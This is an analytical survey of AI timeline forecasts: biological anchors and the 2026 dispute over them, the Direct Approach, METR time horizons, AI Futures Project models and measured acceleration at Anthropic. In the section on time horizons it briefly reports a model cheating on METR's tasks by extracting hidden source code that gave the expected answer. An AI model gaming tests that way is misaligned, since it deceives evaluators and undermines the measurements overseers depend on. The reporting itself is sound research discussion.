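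The large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of 30. In the simplified example, effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, this takes 11.7 years instead of 21.6, which moves the crossing date from 2042 to about the end of 2031. The wait would be 13.1 years if only the figure for algorithms were corrected, and 17.9 if only the figure for physical compute were.

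When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model, which also includes AI speeding up its own development, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

### Why the estimate for algorithms was low

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They found that it had fallen 44-fold, an improvement of about 70 per cent a year. Cotra lowered this rate to between 20 and 40 per cent for transformative AI.

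Measured in orders of magnitude, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30 and 200 per cent, and the choice of study accounts for the rest. Alexander thinks the studies differ because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Christiano had found a similar pattern in chess, where new software cut the computation needed only 50-fold at the 1995 level of play but far more at the 2015 level.

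The 200 per cent figure measures progress on language models, and progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower. It is also hard to reconcile with Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would cut the medium-horizon requirement by at most 1,000-fold in total. At threefold a year, algorithms would reach that cap in 2026. If the cap were right, physical compute alone would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which would take about 16 years from 2020 and give 2036 instead of 2031. Crox's correction therefore brings the date forward to 2031 only if algorithms keep improving past Cotra's cap.

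### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Alexander concluded that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except one parameter. AI had improved through larger training runs, people could measure that improvement in effective compute, and the trends had stayed fairly smooth. Correcting the growth rates produced a forecast "which would have seemed valuable and prescient". He found this encouraging for forecasting in general, but also saw it as a warning that one bad estimate can ruin a careful project.

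A reply on the forum LessWrong rejected this on several grounds, one of which concerned reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet AI kept improving quickly, because developers had found that models do better when they spend more compute on answering. According to the reply, this was the kind of unforeseen route that Yudkowsky had predicted.

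Alexander had anticipated the point. He agreed that something changed in 2024 but thought it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A reader who took a middle position put the gain at about two years of progress, but argued that it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training because letting a model reason for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

Reasoning models are still large networks that developers train with ever more compute, so calling them a new paradigm seems a stretch. But Cotra's model counts only training compute, so it omits the compute that models use to answer questions. That compute has contributed to recent progress, though how much is still unclear.

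The reply also objected to averaging the anchors. Alexander had noted that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, leaving a result close to the medium-horizon anchor alone. According to the reply, this doesn't make the estimate trustworthy, because the sensible middle comes from averaging absurd extremes. Quick estimates work when each input is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, and five of them typically combine to less than a factor of five. But Cotra's inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and some might be irrelevant.

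Since AGI has not arrived, both sides judge the forecast against what people now expect. Crox's 2030 looks right to Alexander because it matches current opinion, but many current forecasters extrapolate from the same growth in compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

Yudkowsky is also hard to score, because he declined to give a distribution and conceded only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. If AGI arrives in the next ten years, he will have been right that 2050 was too late. He thought so because he expected either deep learning to succeed early or somebody to find a better method in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first is happening, though in 2021 Yudkowsky considered it the less likely of the two.

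Whether the error did any harm depends on how funders used the report. The LessWrong reply suggests that it made their decisions worse. In the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant with some inside knowledge agrees that Open Philanthropy's view in about 2020 amounted to a median of roughly thirty years, but recalls that it also published reports pointing to much later and much earlier dates, and that the aim was to improve the debate. Cotra's forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, so a funder who read the whole distribution had a reason to prepare for an early date, though a weaker one than today's figures provide.

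### What the anchors contributed

If correcting the growth rates fixed the forecast, the anchors may have mattered little. The table shows the year in which effective compute would reach each anchor's median if it started at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew at a constant rate, without Cotra's ceilings.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
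| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the measured growth rate, an error of one order of magnitude in R moves the date by only about a year, so anchors 13 orders of magnitude apart give dates 12 or 13 years apart. As long as that growth lasts, which anchor is right matters much less than it did in 2020.

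This growth probably can't last to the bottom of the table. Reaching the medium-horizon median in 2031 would take a training run of about 10^29 physical FLOP, which at the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 would use roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly electricity. Reaching the evolution median in 2037 would take about 5 × 10^32 FLOP and more than three years of the world's current electricity generation. Better chips would reduce the electricity needed in both cases. If growth slows in the early 2030s, the dates spread out again, and choosing 10^38 instead of 10^34 moves the forecast to a different decade.

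The anchors also supplied the range of compute requirements, which the forecast needs to turn growth rates into a date. That range rests on comparisons with brains and evolution that Yudkowsky considers worthless, and nobody can check its upper part yet.

The critics' corrections also can't simply be combined. At Cotra's growth rates, someone who disputed only her requirement would have needed to cut R to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP to get a date of 2030. At the measured rates, effective compute passed that figure in 2025, and transformative AI did not appear. Anyone who accepts the faster growth must therefore accept a requirement higher than that or attribute the delay to something other than compute.

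Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because AI systems can do tasks that take people a few seconds and the economy hasn't been transformed. But he misreads the anchor, which holds that a model trained on short examples with about 10^31 FLOP could then do long tasks. The anchor can be tested when effective compute reaches that level, in about 2028 according to the table. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived some years later, forecasters should move the 25 per cent that Cotra gave to the two lowest anchors onto the others. By the same rough calculation, her median would stay at the medium horizon.

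## Forecasts based on measured AI progress

Cotra's forecast depended most on R, the compute needed to train transformative AI. Nobody could measure R directly, so she estimated it from brains and evolution. Forecasters have since looked for a quantity they can measure on today's AI systems and extrapolate.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that the biological anchors had too many adjustable inputs, and that nobody could check them before human-level AI arrived because they were only about human-level AI. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from how well language models predict text.

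A model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is its average surprise at the tokens people actually wrote. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the loss falls smoothly as the network and its training data grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms add up to the gap between the model and a perfect imitator of people, which shrinks with more compute but never reaches zero.

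To interpret the gap, Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. For an ideal judge, each token supplies an average amount of evidence equal to the gap, so halving the gap doubles the number of tokens the judge needs. Human judges need more tokens, and Epoch AI's staff guessed about 53 times more, though they disagreed widely. If an expert could read a whole scientific paper (about 5,600 tokens) without being able to tell whether a model wrote it, the model could presumably do the work of writing one.

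With Hoffmann's constants as Epoch AI gives them, a training run of 10^25 FLOP leaves a gap of about 0.14 per token. An ideal judge would be 90 per cent sure after about 13 tokens, and a human judge after about 680, or 500 words. The gap shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154, so fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute. A 5,600-token paper would need roughly 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI's staff had a central guess nearer 21,000 tokens for the length required, which would need about 10^35 FLOP.

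This is an upper bound because imitating a scientist is harder than matching a scientist's ability. A model that experts can't distinguish from a scientist must be about as capable as one, but a capable machine may be easy to spot, like a Go program that wins with moves no person would play. Researchers may also find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human reasoning.

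The bound is uncertain, though, because it assumes that Hoffmann's formula holds for ten more orders of magnitude of compute and that enough training text exists. The formula pairs 10^35 FLOP with several times 10^18 training tokens, more than 10,000 times the stock of public human text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

The Direct Approach didn't narrow the range much either. The staff's guesses about the judge and the length of text imply an 80 per cent range of about 18 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's distribution spans 22. But people can test these guesses. Barnett and Besiroglu propose paying volunteers to label a text as human or artificial while it appears word by word, which would measure how much slower the volunteers are than an ideal judge.

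Epoch AI combined the bound with trends in spending, chips and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It lowered the compute requirement to allow for more efficient methods, and assumed that algorithms improve a little over twofold a year, whereas Cotra assumed about 1.3-fold. The median date was 2029, with a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 91 per cent chance by 2100. Epoch AI warned that these results came from extrapolation and were not its considered view.

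### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success rate against the time experts need, and finds where the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should finish about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may need only minutes to do so.

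In March 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For more recent models, the doubling time is closer to four months. Going from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings. Agents would reach that horizon in 2029 at the slower rate and in September 2027 at the faster one.

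The measurements are rough. When METR (2026) revised the tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The top of the error range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

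The recent pace of growth may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, but projects a return to seven months by the end of 2026. Developers had been raising the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising for long.

### From a horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses these horizons in its AI Futures Model to forecast when a company will have an Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers choose the horizon they think such an AI would have and estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to reach it. The model then calculates when a company will have that much, accounting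 for AI speeding up the research.

Choosing the horizon is a matter of judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80 per cent horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Partly because of these changes, his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

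In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted "huge weaknesses" in the method. They didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. An agent might handle very long tasks of the kind METR can score and still be unable to run a software project.

People disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the one before. Going from a 50-minute horizon to one of 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 11.2 doublings, or 45 months at a steady four months each. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, the same growth would take 28 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. A few years of noisy data can't reliably distinguish the two curves.

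### Extrapolating the coding speed-up

They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Uplift is 1 when AI is no help, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂(19), or 4.25 doublings, and takes about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time, using other figures that Lifland and colleagues discuss.

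| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| The target is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR experiment. METR thinks its result was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. These two estimates of how much AI helps now differ by far more than the competing guesses about the target, yet the resulting dates are less than three years apart. With Cotra's anchors, the choice of target alone could move the date by decades.

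A third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and took this as a reason for more confidence. However, he chose the inputs to each, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the three forecasters might have leaned towards their existing views.

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland adjusted the model's results by their own judgement, reaching final medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 respectively. Lifland put a 10 per cent chance on a date after October 2070, to allow for mistakes in the model and for the possibility that data would be a tighter limit than it assumed.

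### The acceleration at Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence moved all three. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up its research. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

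The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

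In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but had no part in the study, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than twofold. Progress comes from better algorithms and from training compute. Training compute had not accelerated, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about tenfold.

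Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. These figures cover research labour, which is broader than coding. If coding uplift were also 10, the Automated Coder would be about five months away under the August formula.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of that much acceleration by November at under 4 per cent. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace of *AI 2027*. They now put the acceleration five months ahead of that scenario. Forecasts based on measurements can also miss badly, and this one, like Cotra's, underestimated the speed of progress.

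Their new target was an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Some of their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
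| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method depends on model settings that the forecasters had recently thought unlikely. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast date moved later. All six forecasters nonetheless expect such an AI to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

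### The dissenters

In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues think a similar milestone might well arrive before 2028. Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which is more demanding than replacing AI researchers. Part of the thirteen-year gap between 2027 and 2040 therefore comes from different definitions, but the two probabilities show that the forecasters also disagree about timing.

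*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on tasks a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But some evidence supports the slower view. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

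*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with figures on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected time horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, as they have on METR's tasks, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of only about 20 months. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, and if that continues, the gap will keep widening.

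### Resources, learning and possibility

Much of the dispute is about how far progress on easily checked tasks, such as mathematics and code, carries over to work that is hard to check quickly, such as choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify.

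On the other side, Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. Those tasks were also checkable, so the results don't settle the question.

Forecasters also disagree about resources, especially how much research depends on experiments rather than labour. If the two matter equally, as Cotra assumes, making researchers a hundred times more productive speeds up algorithmic progress tenfold. If labour counts for only a quarter, the speed-up is about threefold, and companies would soon be limited by their supply of chips. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody knows how capabilities will respond to further growth in effective compute. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times more effective compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress.

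None of these forecasters argues that a computer can't do what a human researcher does. Erdil gives 2040 as a date for full automation, which assumes that it is possible. Even Lifland, who in August allowed for dates after 2070, did so because of doubts about data and about his model. Landgrebe and Smith still argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, because nobody can model the systems behind human intelligence in a form that a computer could run. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program could exist, but argue that machine learning can't find it in any realistic time.
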